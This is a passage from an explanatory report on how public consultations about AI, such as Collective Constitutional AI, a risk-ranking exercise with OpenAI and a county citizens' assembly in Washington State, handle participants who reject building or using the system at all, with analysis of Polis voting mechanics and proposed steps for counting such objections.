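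In the kidney dilemmas, by contrast, Dickerson and colleagues found that untrained models rarely chose to flip a coin. People in the kidney survey did so about 30% of the time. The models also rarely chose the third answer when it was "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "I need more information" instead. Some researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents. Depending on the model and the format, such a survey could produce almost no refusals or almost only refusals.

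## How do public-input processes for AI treat people who reject the question?

The best-documented public-input processes on AI had no place for the view that a system should not be built, and their organisers have not published how many people expressed it. In one process, moderators deleted a statement of this view because the organisers could not act on it. Assemblies give objectors more time to speak, but a narrow remit or a high voting threshold can still keep their view out of the recommendations.

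### Following one objection through Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on statements online. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in enough detail to work out how the process would have treated someone who thought "this system should not be built".

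A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. People could take part only if they said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Pilots without this screen had produced a lot of off-topic text. The screen would have admitted a well-informed opponent of AI but excluded someone who avoids the whole subject. The data would have given no sign that such people were missing, as with the vegetarians in the German survey on farm animals.

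The web page was headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", and people read there that the chatbot "will be widely used". Objectors therefore learned at the start that the chatbot would exist whatever they answered. Anyone who didn't want to help make it could close the page, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many did.

The organisers also wrote 21 seed statements to start off the voting, all describing how an AI should or should not behave, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." In pilots without seeds, people had often proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise, so the seeds may have discouraged objections as well as confused statements. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds affected the outcome much, because mainly the first voters would have seen them. But in the published votes, three of the seeds each received more than 900 votes,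 so nearly everyone must have seen those three.

Participants could add a statement only after voting on 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer. This rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but people who did not want the chatbot at all had to judge or pass on up to 30 rules for it before they could say so. They could also object through a separate feedback form, but it asked for their name and email address. Huang and colleagues report that nobody used the form to describe a negative experience.

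The Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated the statements alone, would most likely have removed the objection. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and statements that were irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* adds that they removed statements that were technically infeasible or concerned the product's capabilities. Neither account gives the number removed for each reason.

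The moderators removed statements as irrelevant if changing the chatbot's written rules could not bring them about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." The statement "this system should not be built" fails the same test, because a chatbot's rules cannot stop it from existing. The moderators also removed a statement that people with criminal records should not be allowed to use AI, so even a limit on who may use the technology could be out of scope.

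Some objections may have survived in a weaker form, because the moderators rewrote statements where they could instead of deleting them. For example, they might have changed "Don't build machines that will rule us" to "The AI should not rule humans", which would express the same worry without the demand not to build such machines.

Suppose that the moderators had let the original objection through. Other participants could then have agreed with it, and the published votes would show how many did. To enter the "constitution", as Anthropic calls the chatbot's list of rules, it would also have needed a high score for "group-aware consensus". Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the score was

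share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A statement that both groups supported equally therefore needed about 85% agreement in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% wanted to delay or ban superhuman AI. A statement with that level of support in both groups would have scored 0.41.

Ideas needed far more than a simple majority to enter the public's constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The researchers chose the threshold of 0.723 because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, not because they thought it was the right level of agreement.

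Finally, the researchers reworded the successful statements to begin "Choose the response that...", because Anthropic's training method has a model compare two answers and pick the one that better fits a principle. The view that nobody should build the system gives no reason to prefer one answer to another. The closest principle in the public's constitution is to choose the answer "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This might reassure someone who fears being ruled by machines, but it does not meet the demand to stop building them.

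Huang and colleagues have a reasonable defence for leaving such a demand out of the constitution. They asked how a chatbot should behave, and they acknowledge that their process does not cover a company's wider decisions about developing AI. But this does not explain why they published no count of objections. Leaving objections out also weakens their argument that the high level of agreement lowers the risk that some groups will reject the rules. Participants voted only on statements that had passed moderation, so their votes can't show how many people reject the whole project.

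### What Polis does when someone passes or leaves

On Polis, the button for passing on a statement reads "Pass / Unsure". We can write votes to agree, disagree and pass as 1, −1 and 0 in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most of the table is usually empty, because few people vote on everything. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. Polis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map and groups people who are close together on it.

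Suppose 100 people vote on a statement, and 80 agree, 10 disagree and 10 pass. The average vote is (80 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.7. The map depends on how far each person's vote is from this average.

| What the person did | Value in the table | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1 | +0.3 |
| Passed | 0 | −0.7 |
| Disagreed | −1 | −1.7 |
| Left before seeing the statement | 0.7 (filled in) | 0 |

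Someone who leaves looks average on every statement they did not see. Passing on a popular statement moves a participant in the same direction as disagreeing with it, though less far. An objector who passes on every rule may therefore be grouped with people who dislike honesty or politeness in a chatbot.

People who leave a Polis discussion very early do not appear in its groups. A person must often cast at least seven votes to be included, according to *Minimum Voting Threshold* in the Computational Democracy Project's Polis documentation. For those who stay longer, nishio recalls in *Polis discussion with Dr. Okumura* that the software adjusts each person's position for the number of votes they cast. This should reduce the pull towards the centre of the map caused by filling in missing votes with averages.

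Passing also affected which rules entered the constitution. In the published votes, 512 people agreed that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, 247 disagreed and 167 passed. The published agreement scores, 53% in one group and 59% in the other, must include passes in the total, because overall agreement would otherwise be 67%. So a person who passed on everything lowered each rule's score as much as a person who disagreed with everything.

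Huang and colleagues interpreted passes as "neutrality or indecision". They measured how divided people were about a statement with

polarisation = (1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|) × share who do not pass

If people split evenly and nobody passes, the measure is 1, its maximum. If 60% pass and the rest split evenly, it falls to 0.4. The lower score makes sense if the 60% have no opinion. But if they are refusing to take part in designing the chatbot, the measure makes the public look more united as more people refuse. Huang and colleagues say they did not analyze which statements people tended to pass on.

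Some displays make passes even harder to interpret. An example in the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* uses yellow both for a pass and for a statement the person did not see. The charts by Huang and colleagues use separate colours for the two.

A pass can also keep other people from seeing a statement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied the software's code and the records of 119 Polis conversations. When Polis chooses what to show next, it gives each statement a priority of

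[(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes so far, and E measures how strongly the statement separates the groups. The term p is roughly the share of passes, calculated as (passes + 1) ÷ (S + 2), and a is roughly the share of agreements, calculated as (agreements + 1) ÷ (S + 2). The last factor gives new statements a temporary boost.

Among statements with the same E and five votes each, one with five agreements has 36 times the priority of one with five disagreements and 1,296 times that of one with five passes. An objection to building a chatbot would look out of place among rules for the chatbot's behaviour, so the first people to read it might well pass. It would regain some priority if it divided the groups.

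The project's published votes contain a possible example. One participant submitted five statements in less than 80 seconds. Four of them, including "The AI should promote good mental health", were popular and received 107 to 126 votes each. The fifth was "The AI should not give advice", which rejects one of the main uses of a chatbot. It received 61 votes (27 agreed, 25 disagreed and 9 passed) and did not enter the constitution. Polis used the priority formula at the time, which would explain the lower vote count, although the moderators may also have approved this statement later than the others.

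Moderators can still reject a statement after people have voted on it. Polis then ignores those votes when it groups people, and it does not tell the author what happened. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected. Participants cast 89% of them, and the rest were "agree" votes that Polis automatically recorded for the author. All these votes remain in the files organisers can download.

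Even if an objection stays in the vote, its supporters may not appear as a separate group. Polis can report only two to five groups, and it reported two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had this figure. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards, though Gelauff does not say the new numbers are more accurate. A small group of committed objectors could easily be part of a larger group in one calculation and separate in another.

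### A deleted statement in the risk exercise with OpenAI

The clearest record of an objection comes from an exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in June 2023, with OpenAI committed to considering the results and responding to them. The organization's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that 1,000 Americans voted on pairs of endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". Each ending named something the speaker wanted to make sure of, and participants could add their own.

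An opponent of AI could complete this sentence with "nobody builds it", so the wording made it a little easier to reject AI than a request for chatbot rules would have. But the moderators removed statements that the organisers could not act on. The report gives "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" as an example, but does not say how many similar statements there were.

The opposite view stayed in the vote, as a statement that developers should "get rid of regulations" and let AI "run wild". It came last of 136 statements. Participants could therefore vote on having no regulation but not on having no AI. The report's first finding is that people want regulation and reject the "Wild West". The votes support this, but someone who wanted no AI would probably have voted for strict regulation as the next best option, and the results would then count that person as a supporter of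 well-regulated AI.

The organisers set this limit because they wanted to find risks for which researchers could develop evaluations (tests of how AI systems behave), and a demand for no AI does not suggest a test. But they relaxed the limit when many of the most popular statements concerned oversight and government, which went beyond such tests, and widened their recommendations to include them. They could also have reported the objections without recommending a ban.

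Deleting participants' statements was also a loss because participants wrote all of the top five endings, even though they wrote only 44 of the 136 and the organisers wrote the other 92.

### Company consultations since 2025

OpenAI's later consultation on its Model Spec gave people more room to explain themselves by letting them add written reasons to their rankings. The *CoVal* researchers removed some entries as irrelevant, but it is unclear whether any of these were objections to the consultation itself, or whether OpenAI counted such objections. It is also unclear whether the Collective Intelligence Project counts them in its Global Dialogues, a series of surveys about AI conducted around the world.

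*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the university's November 2025 online forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Before giving their views, the 503 participants in the United States and India read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. The partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, all of which have a commercial interest in such technology. Academics and civil society groups checked the materials for balance, but the announcement does not say who chose the questions.

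The forum asked how companies should develop and deploy agents. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. The announcement therefore covers people who would accept agents under certain conditions, but it does not mention anyone who would refuse them altogether. It also gives no percentages for any view. Deliberative polls normally include a private questionnaire, so the organisers could easily have asked participants whether they rejected agents altogether.

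A month earlier, the same laboratory had based its agenda on a law instead of taking it from a group of companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI act, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people. This gave the public a say on rules that bind companies. But someone who thinks no algorithm should make such decisions would still have been discussing how to regulate those algorithms.

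Organisers can ask a more open question that allows the answer "none". *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026) reports a March 2026 exercise in which 62 people considered what kind of AI use they would accept in care, government and everyday life. One of the 20 statements called for slowing down AI until people understand its effects, and 64% agreed with it while 24% disagreed. With so few participants, these percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

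### An assembly in a county that already used AI

In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held a civic assembly on its own use of AI. The organisers mailed 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents by lottery to represent the population, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Only 29 took part, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Neither source explains why the other 11 did not. Some may have been busy, and some may have thought the county had already decided.

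The published question for the Snohomish County assembly was "How should your local government use AI?" In an earlier announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the National Civic League worded it even more narrowly, as how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. Both versions assume the county will use AI. The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly and agreed to receive its recommendations. KNKX describes the topic more openly, as how the county should use AI "or if it should at all". Some participants arrived opposed to any use of AI.

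Participants soon learned that the county already had several AI tools, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One participant swore and asked why they were there if the county was already using these things. This participant was rejecting the purpose of the exercise, and had some grounds for doing so. Participants could not ask county staff to explain the decisions, because the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

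Hillary Moralez, another participant, had hoped to "just stop everything" but came to see this as "completely not an option". She also said she had come to understand how AI could help with services such as translation. Like the people who changed their answers in the British water survey, she may have changed her mind, set her objection aside because she could not win, or done some of both.

The assembly could still reject particular uses of AI, but apparently not AI as a whole, and KNKX mentions no vote on that wider question. Participants discussed barring staff from using AI for emails, and one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%. Moralez said that almost everyone hated AI phone calls. The final recommendations included requiring that humans always make the final decisions.

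Other objections fell outside the remit. Jessica Rhodes wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres and said that the facilitators kept steering the group "back on point". Jillian Youngblood, who directs the organisation that ran the assembly, replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the facilitators added them as an appendix to the final report. This preserved their proposals, but it depended on a few people doing extra work and arguing for it.

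Participants voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Cascade PBS (2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 recommendations passed. If all 29 people voted, a recommendation needed 24 votes, so six opponents could block it. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees and not to replace whole departments received 79%, which matches 23 of 29 votes, so it probably failed by one vote.

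The final report also listed proposals with between 50% and 80% support under the heading "broad support". This is more informative than listing only the winners. But a call to stop using AI would have appeared in neither list if it had won 14 of the 29 votes, just under half.

Later summaries can easily omit this disagreement. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI, states that the assembly did not oppose the county's use of AI in principle. This fairly describes what the assembly recommended, but it leaves out that some members had wanted the county to use no AI.

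Objectors in Snohomish County can still speak at the county's usual public meetings and hearings before it adopts a policy, according to the Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*. People who answer a company's online survey usually have no second chance to speak.

Comparing an assembly's members with the wider public is one way to check whether it has missed people who reject the question. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the proposals of 40 citizens with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. If organisers asked assembly members the same survey questions before they met, they could see whether opponents of AI were less likely to attend.

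### Asking the public how fast AI should develop

All these organisers chose questions about technology that companies were already building or governments were already using. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes asking a citizens' assembly the bigger question of how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

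Landemore and Tang start from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, but neither company can safely slow down alone. The same is true of the United States and China. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory situation in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The hunters all prefer the stag, so one leaves only if they doubt that the others will stay.

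On this view, the companies and countries need some assurance that their rivals are slowing down too. Independent evaluators could check what each company is doing. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies bring them in and set the standards they use. So Landemore and Tang also want a witness whom all sides find credible.

The argument depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to winning the race. If one government would rather win, better assurance will not stop it from racing. An assembly's decision would then need some other source of power.

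This remit would be a clear improvement for someone who thinks that nobody should build a system, because calling for a halt would no longer be off topic. But a question about pace can still assume that development continues, so the organisers would have to make clear whether "stop" is a permitted answer. Some people would also deny that an assembly has the right to decide for everyone else, and the organisers would need a way to record that objection.

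### Who has published a count?

The accounts of Collective Constitutional AI, the risk exercise, the Stanford forum on agents and the Snohomish assembly do not include a count of people who rejected the question. The table also includes OpenAI's Model Spec consultation and the Global Dialogues, for which it is unclear whether a count was reported.

| Process | Who set the question | Was "do not build it" or "do not use it" open? | Published count of objections |
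|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No | None |
| Risk exercise with OpenAI | Collective Intelligence Project | No, moderators removed it | None |
| OpenAI's Model Spec consultation | OpenAI | Not in the rankings | Unclear |
| Global Dialogues | Collective Intelligence Project | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stanford forum on AI agents | Unclear, with six companies as partners | Unclear | None in the announcement |
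| Snohomish County assembly | The organisers, with the council's support | For particular uses | None reported |

An outsider could count some of the people who rejected the question in Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic published the data from before and after it removed about 850 statements as invalid. One person could read these short statements in a day and note which ones reject the chatbot, the company or the exercise. The count would be a minimum, because people who closed the page or left before their thirtieth vote had no chance to write a statement.

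## Is rejecting the question an answer that AI developers should count?

A developer that claims to report what the public wants from AI should count the people who reject its question, but as a separate result, not as votes against every proposed rule. Most arguments for leaving out their objections apply only to counting them as votes.

### The argument for counting objections

The argument has three premises:

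1. The developer says its process shows what the public wants from AI.
2. "Nobody should build this" is a view about what people want from AI.
3. A report that leaves out a view many participants hold misstates what the public wants.

Organisers do make the claim about what the public wants. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, which announced the group's first alignment assemblies, argued that market incentives among a few firms could not set a public vision of "what we do and don't want from AI". But the two pilots it described asked about risks and about how models should behave when values conflict. Neither topic covers whether people want the technology at all.

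A developer can avoid the argument by saying only "we asked 1,000 people to choose between draft rules, and these rules won", because that is not a claim about the public's view of its product. Huang and colleagues defended Collective Constitutional AI in roughly this way. But a developer that relies on this defence cannot also cite the exercise as evidence that the public accepts its chatbot.

Refusing a question can express a value, though an economist might see it as a failure to state one. The philosopher Mark Sagoff describes an example in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981). Parents in Lewiston, New York, lived near buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project and had learned of leukaemia cases among local children. At a meeting, officials told them that smokers run greater risks. One speaker suggested that the residents would choose to live near the site if they knew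 the facts and could decide in a free market, and later called them "neurotic". The residents didn't see what an analysis of their willingness to pay had to do with their questions, which were what the dangers were and why anyone was entitled to impose them.

Sagoff explains such conflicts by distinguishing people's roles as consumers and as citizens. Consumers try to get what they want for themselves, while citizens judge what is right for the community. The two roles often conflict in the same person. Sagoff, for example, bought drinks in disposable bottles while urging a state senator to ban them. A citizen's judgement can be right or wrong, so other people should answer it with reasons. Sagoff points out that economists treat their own belief in efficiency this way, since they argue for it and never ask what they would pay for it.

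The essay does not discuss protest responses, but it suggests that someone who won't put a price on an eagle is a citizen refusing a question meant for consumers, much as a person might refuse to sell something they think nobody should own. In a later essay, reprinted in the Environmental Law Institute's *Community Based Environmental Decision Making* (2000), Sagoff wrote the questionnaire that economists would need if they wanted to measure personal benefit. It asks people to ignore what is right or wrong and say what they would pay for the satisfaction they expect to feel if the Gettysburg battlefield survives. Few people who care about Gettysburg would think the answer expressed their view.

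Economists have a good reply, which Sagoff quotes. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, assumed that people rank states of society by whatever standards they think relevant, including moral ones. On this view, it makes no difference whether a preference is selfish or principled. But the reply also supports counting objections. A world without the chatbot is a state of society too, and some people rank it first, so a process that offers only worlds with the chatbot leaves out their first choice.

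### If answers express attitudes

The psychologists Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) offer a different reason to take refusals seriously. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, they argue that the sums people name in valuation surveys express how much they like or dislike something, rather than economic preferences. They draw on a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum assessed public issues such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support, importance, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The researchers ranked 37 issues by the average answer on each measure. The ranking by willingness to pay was close to the other three, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings.

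This evidence concerns the sums people named, so applying it to people who refused is an extrapolation. But if money is only one way to express an attitude, a person who refuses to name a sum may have the same attitude as someone who offers $100, and could express it by rating the issue's importance. Researchers would then lack a payment figure for that person but still know what the person thinks. Ratings and payments are less closely linked for individuals than for averages. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, with 190 people, the typical correlation between a person's ratings and their payments was 0.51.

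The same theory is a reason to distrust any exact count of objectors, because attitudes depend heavily on how researchers ask. In one experiment, people offered an average of about $20 to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills when researchers first mentioned $5, and $143 when they first mentioned $400. The share of people who object to an AI consultation could well shift similarly with the wording.

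Kahneman and colleagues also suggest a way to use people's attitudes even when they don't know what should be done. When American juries set punitive damages in dollars, jurors largely agree about how outrageous a company's behaviour was, but the sums they award are erratic. The researchers propose that jurors state how severe the punishment should be and leave a judge to turn this into money. Similarly, people can say how strongly they object to an AI system without knowing what the company should do about it.

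### What a count leaves out

The claim that omission misstates the public's view is the weakest of the three premises. Leaving out a few objectors changes little, and researchers who write "we removed 90 people who rejected the question" have not misled anyone. The premise therefore supports a modest duty to publish the number removed.

Sagoff would want the developer to reply to objectors as well as count them. A company that only adds "9% objected" to a chart has turned a moral argument back into a preference, which it can then ignore because 9% is a small share. Sagoff thinks people should judge ideas by the reasons for them, and legislatures should settle such conflicts by debate and then a vote.

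But some people object for poor reasons. Sagoff imagines a visitor who wants a restaurant rebuilt in the middle of the Gettysburg battlefield, and says this proposal deserves less weight than a historian's. Someone who opposes a chatbot because they think it records their dreams has objected sincerely, and the developer should count the objection and correct the mistake.

### Why a developer might leave objections out

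A company that asks the public for rules on how its AI should behave needs answers about behavior. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements for useful feedback: people should find it natural to give, it should reveal their values, and developers should be able to use it to align a system. The paper says that comments in an open text box may meet the first two requirements, but not the third with the methods of the time. "Don't build it" fails the third requirement even with better methods, because training a chatbot on that sentence will not improve its answers about medicine.

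An objection to AI also doesn't show which values the person would want an AI to follow. Someone who wants no chatbot might prefer a cautious one to a blunt one, or the reverse, or might not care. Counting the objection as a vote for either would be a guess.

A small group could also block almost any rule if each objection counted against every rule. In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both opinion groups. Suppose 6% of each group disagreed with every rule on principle, and 90% of the others agreed with a particular rule. Agreement would be 0.94 × 90%, or 84.6%, and the rule would fail. The objectors would gain little, because the company would still release the chatbot and would presumably write the missing rules itself.

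An organised campaign could do this deliberately, especially on an open website where one person can register several accounts. Recruiting a representative sample makes that harder. The effect also depends on the formula for combining answers. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves a 3, gives it 0 to lower the result. The average falls from 5 to 4, while the median stays at 6. Objectors who rated everything 0 would also distort an average more than a median.

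These are good reasons not to treat an objection as a vote on each rule. They don't apply to counting objections separately, because that doesn't block any rule or require guessing how objectors would vote.

The developer may also lack the power to do what objectors ask. Landemore and Tang think AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down, even though more than 1,300 employees of leading companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win. This lack of power may excuse a company from promising to halt AI everywhere, but the company is still responsible for decisions about its own products, such as whether to release a companion chatbot for teenagers.

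Being unable to act on an objection is also not a reason to discard it. The Collective Intelligence Project listed four groups with power over AI's direction: AI companies, their suppliers of hardware and computing, their investors, and policymakers. It planned to bring the public's views to policymakers as well as to the companies. Yet in its risk exercise with OpenAI, moderators deleted an objection to all AI because the organisers could not act on it, even though a legislator could have.

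### "If this system exists anyway, how should it behave?"

A developer can set aside whether the system should exist and ask objectors how it should behave if it does. Opponents of a technology often have strong and useful views about its dangers. Someone who opposes all military robots may still care a great deal about whether they spare civilians.

Asking the conditional question can greatly narrow the range of possible support for a rule. In the earlier consultation example, 420 of 1,000 participants favour the rule, 280 oppose it and 300 reject the question, so support could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. Suppose that 200 of the 300 answer the conditional question, and 150 of them favour the rule. Then 570 participants favour it and the views of only 100 are still unknown, so support is between 57% and 67%.

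The new figure is also easy to misreport. Of the 900 people who answered, 63% favoured the rule, and a press release could turn this into "63% of the public support our chatbot and its rules". But 150 of those 570 people want no chatbot. They rank the possibilities in this order:

no chatbot > chatbot with the rule > chatbot without the rule

The conditional question shows only the order of the last two. Even the 420 who raised no objection may just tolerate the chatbot.

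Some people refuse the conditional question because they think answering it implies consent, and they have a point when the developer is asking. An official who asks "if the river floods, whom should we evacuate first?" doesn't control the river, but a company that asks "if this system exists anyway" is deciding whether it will exist, and the word "anyway" makes that decision sound inevitable. Good rules may also make a product easier to sell, so a helpful answer could bring about what the person opposes.

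Others refuse because they don't want to take part, whatever the result. The American Medical Association's ethics code forbids doctors to participate in executions, even though a doctor might make one less painful. Few people would call that position confused. Baron and Spranca's theory of protected values predicts similar refusals about AI.

The question is fairer when the system is already in use, as in Snohomish County. But an organisation can withdraw a system, so its existence does not settle whether it should stay. The answers should also be read with some caution, because an opponent who hopes the system will fail could vote for the worse rule.

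### When correcting answers removes them

Researchers sometimes try to correct mistakes in people's answers. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this in connection with the kidney survey, in which some people would not choose between two patients. They note that correcting an answer requires a model in which some quirk of behaviour hides the person's "true" values. They ask, without reaching an answer, whether those values correspond to anything real and whether the power to correct could be "abused to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback".

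That work was about indecision and similar effects, not people who reject a question. But the danger of correcting answers is greater with objectors, because the organisation making the correction is often the one they object to. It can also easily dismiss their answers as errors by saying that they misunderstood the task.

Valuation research shows that this can happen without bad faith. When Carson and Mitchell excluded hunters who had refused high offers for their goose permits, the survey method they were defending looked more accurate. In the British water survey, interviewers asked people to reconsider if they had refused to pay, but not if they had agreed. A correction that only moves answers in the direction the organiser wants deserves suspicion, even if each change seems reasonable. Replacing "2" with "200" is different when someone has typed euros into a box for cents, because that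 person would probably welcome the correction.

A related dispute is about answers with moral motives. Some economists have tried to separate the moral part of a payment from the part that reflects personal benefit. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann accept that this may help explain people's answers, but they consider it dangerous to then disqualify the moral part. The AI equivalent would be to keep a participant's views on tone and accuracy but delete their statement that the company should not be doing this.

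Software could make such deletions hard to notice. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a language model to convert a person's written comments on a set of answers into a numerical rating of each one. Another model would then learn to predict ratings from people's characteristics, so that developers could simulate a whole population. The proposal has advantages for ordinary feedback, because people could write freely and developers could correct for over-represented groups. But if someone wrote "a machine should not be answering this", the first model would still have to produce a number for every answer. As a result, nobody in the simulated population could refuse to rate the answers.

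### Refusal and participation for show

Critics of public consultation have long argued that taking part can serve the organiser more than the participants. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former US housing official, ranked forms of participation from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, because asking for people's opinions does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues made a similar case about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and warned of "participation-washing".

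Sagoff saw something like it in Lewiston. When the residents asked for reasons, a chemical company's representative replied that corporations were people, and that people could talk to each other about their feelings and needs. The company offered to listen, but not to justify what it was doing.

On this view, refusing to take part is a considered act. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued in *Informed Refusal* (2016) that medical ethics links informing people with getting their permission but neglects people who understand the request and say no. A developer that treats every refusal as confusion or lack of interest makes the same mistake.

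Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement*, objected that Arnstein's ladder treats power over decisions as the only measure of participation, although people may want different kinds of involvement at different times. A participant might be content to improve a chatbot's answers about diabetes without wanting to run the company. Refusal also has a drawback, because if everyone who distrusts AI companies stays away, the people who remain will write the rules for a chatbot that the refusers' children will still use.

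Using independent organisers, such as the assembly Landemore and Tang propose, would address part of the criticism. But moving a question to an assembly doesn't make it neutral, because deliberative methods may rest on value judgements of their own, as Brouwer and colleagues point out.

The difference between a real consultation and one for show is whether the answers could have changed anything. If a company would have released the same chatbot with the same rules whatever people replied, the people who rejected the question described the consultation more accurately than those who took part.

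### Which decision does an objection concern?

The types of rejection described at the start of the report bear on different decisions, so they should count in different places.

| What the person rejects | The decision it concerns | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| The options | The content of a rule | The standing of both answers |
| The trade-off | The content of a rule | Whether the rule allows exceptions |
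| The use of AI for the task | Deployment, and sometimes content | Whether the system does this task |
| The building of the system | Whether to build or release it | That decision, not the scores of the rules |
| The organiser's right to ask | Who may ask and decide | What the organiser can claim |

People who reject a trade-off are often proposing a rule. Someone who says "Honesty is not for weighing against kindness" is proposing that a chatbot should never tell a kind lie, and other participants can vote on that rule. A developer who discards the response as a refusal to answer loses one of the clearest answers in the data.

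Objections to using AI for a task are harder to classify. Developers could turn "A human being should decide this" into a rule that the chatbot declines such requests and refers people to a professional. That would satisfy someone who worries about bad advice on medication, but not someone who thinks a hospital should not install the system, because a system that declines requests has still been installed.

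An objection to building the system should go to the people who decide whether to build it, inside the company or in government. It should not affect the ranking of the rules unless the person also says how they would rank them if the system were built anyway.

People who object to the organiser deny that the company has the right to act on any of the results. Writing better rules would not resolve their objection, but changing the organiser might. For example, someone who refuses to help a company write a chatbot's rules may be willing to answer the same questions from a legislature.

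## What should an AI process do, step by step, with people who reject its premise?

An AI process should let people object without choosing an answer, ask everyone for their reasons, publish results with and without the objectors, and send each objection to someone who can act on it. The seven steps below are listed in order. Most of the evidence for them comes from valuation surveys, and some steps are based on judgement.

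### 1. Publish what the answers can change

Before writing the question, the organisers should list which decisions are still open, which they have already made, and who makes each one. A company might write: "We have not decided how the chatbot will answer questions about suicide. We will release it in March, whatever this survey finds." Someone who opposes the release then knows that the survey cannot stop it.

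Involve's *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, a draft from a British organisation that runs assemblies, requires organisers to make this kind of statement by declaring at the start what is out of scope or cannot change. Under this standard, participants in Snohomish County could have learned from their invitations that the county already used AI.

Environmental law goes further, requiring that the public take part early, "when all options are open", according to EEB's *Legal Briefing Public Participation in NECPs* (2023), which covers the energy and climate plans of EU countries. Recommendations from UNECE (2014), the United Nations commission for Europe, have a separate section on the "zero option", which means not going ahead at all. Applying this standard to AI is a judgement. A company that consults people about a finished chatbot would not meet it, but can at least be honest about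 which decisions it has already made.

The question should not treat a decision as made when it is still open. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, advises organisers in *Choosing and wording the question* (2023) to share a problem rather than sell a solution. But it also advises against yes/no questions and against the word "should" without a good reason. Organisers who followed this literally would never ask "Should the county use AI?", which some people in Snohomish wanted to discuss. They could instead ask "For which tasks, if any, would you want the county to use AI?", which lets people answer "none".

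### 2. Test the question on people who are likely to object

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) sets out what many economists now regard as good practice for surveys about what people would pay or choose. It recommends at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, more for unfamiliar subjects, and a pilot survey where possible. Participants in these tests should cover the range of people in the population. Seeking out opponents of AI goes a little further than this guidance and is a matter of judgement.

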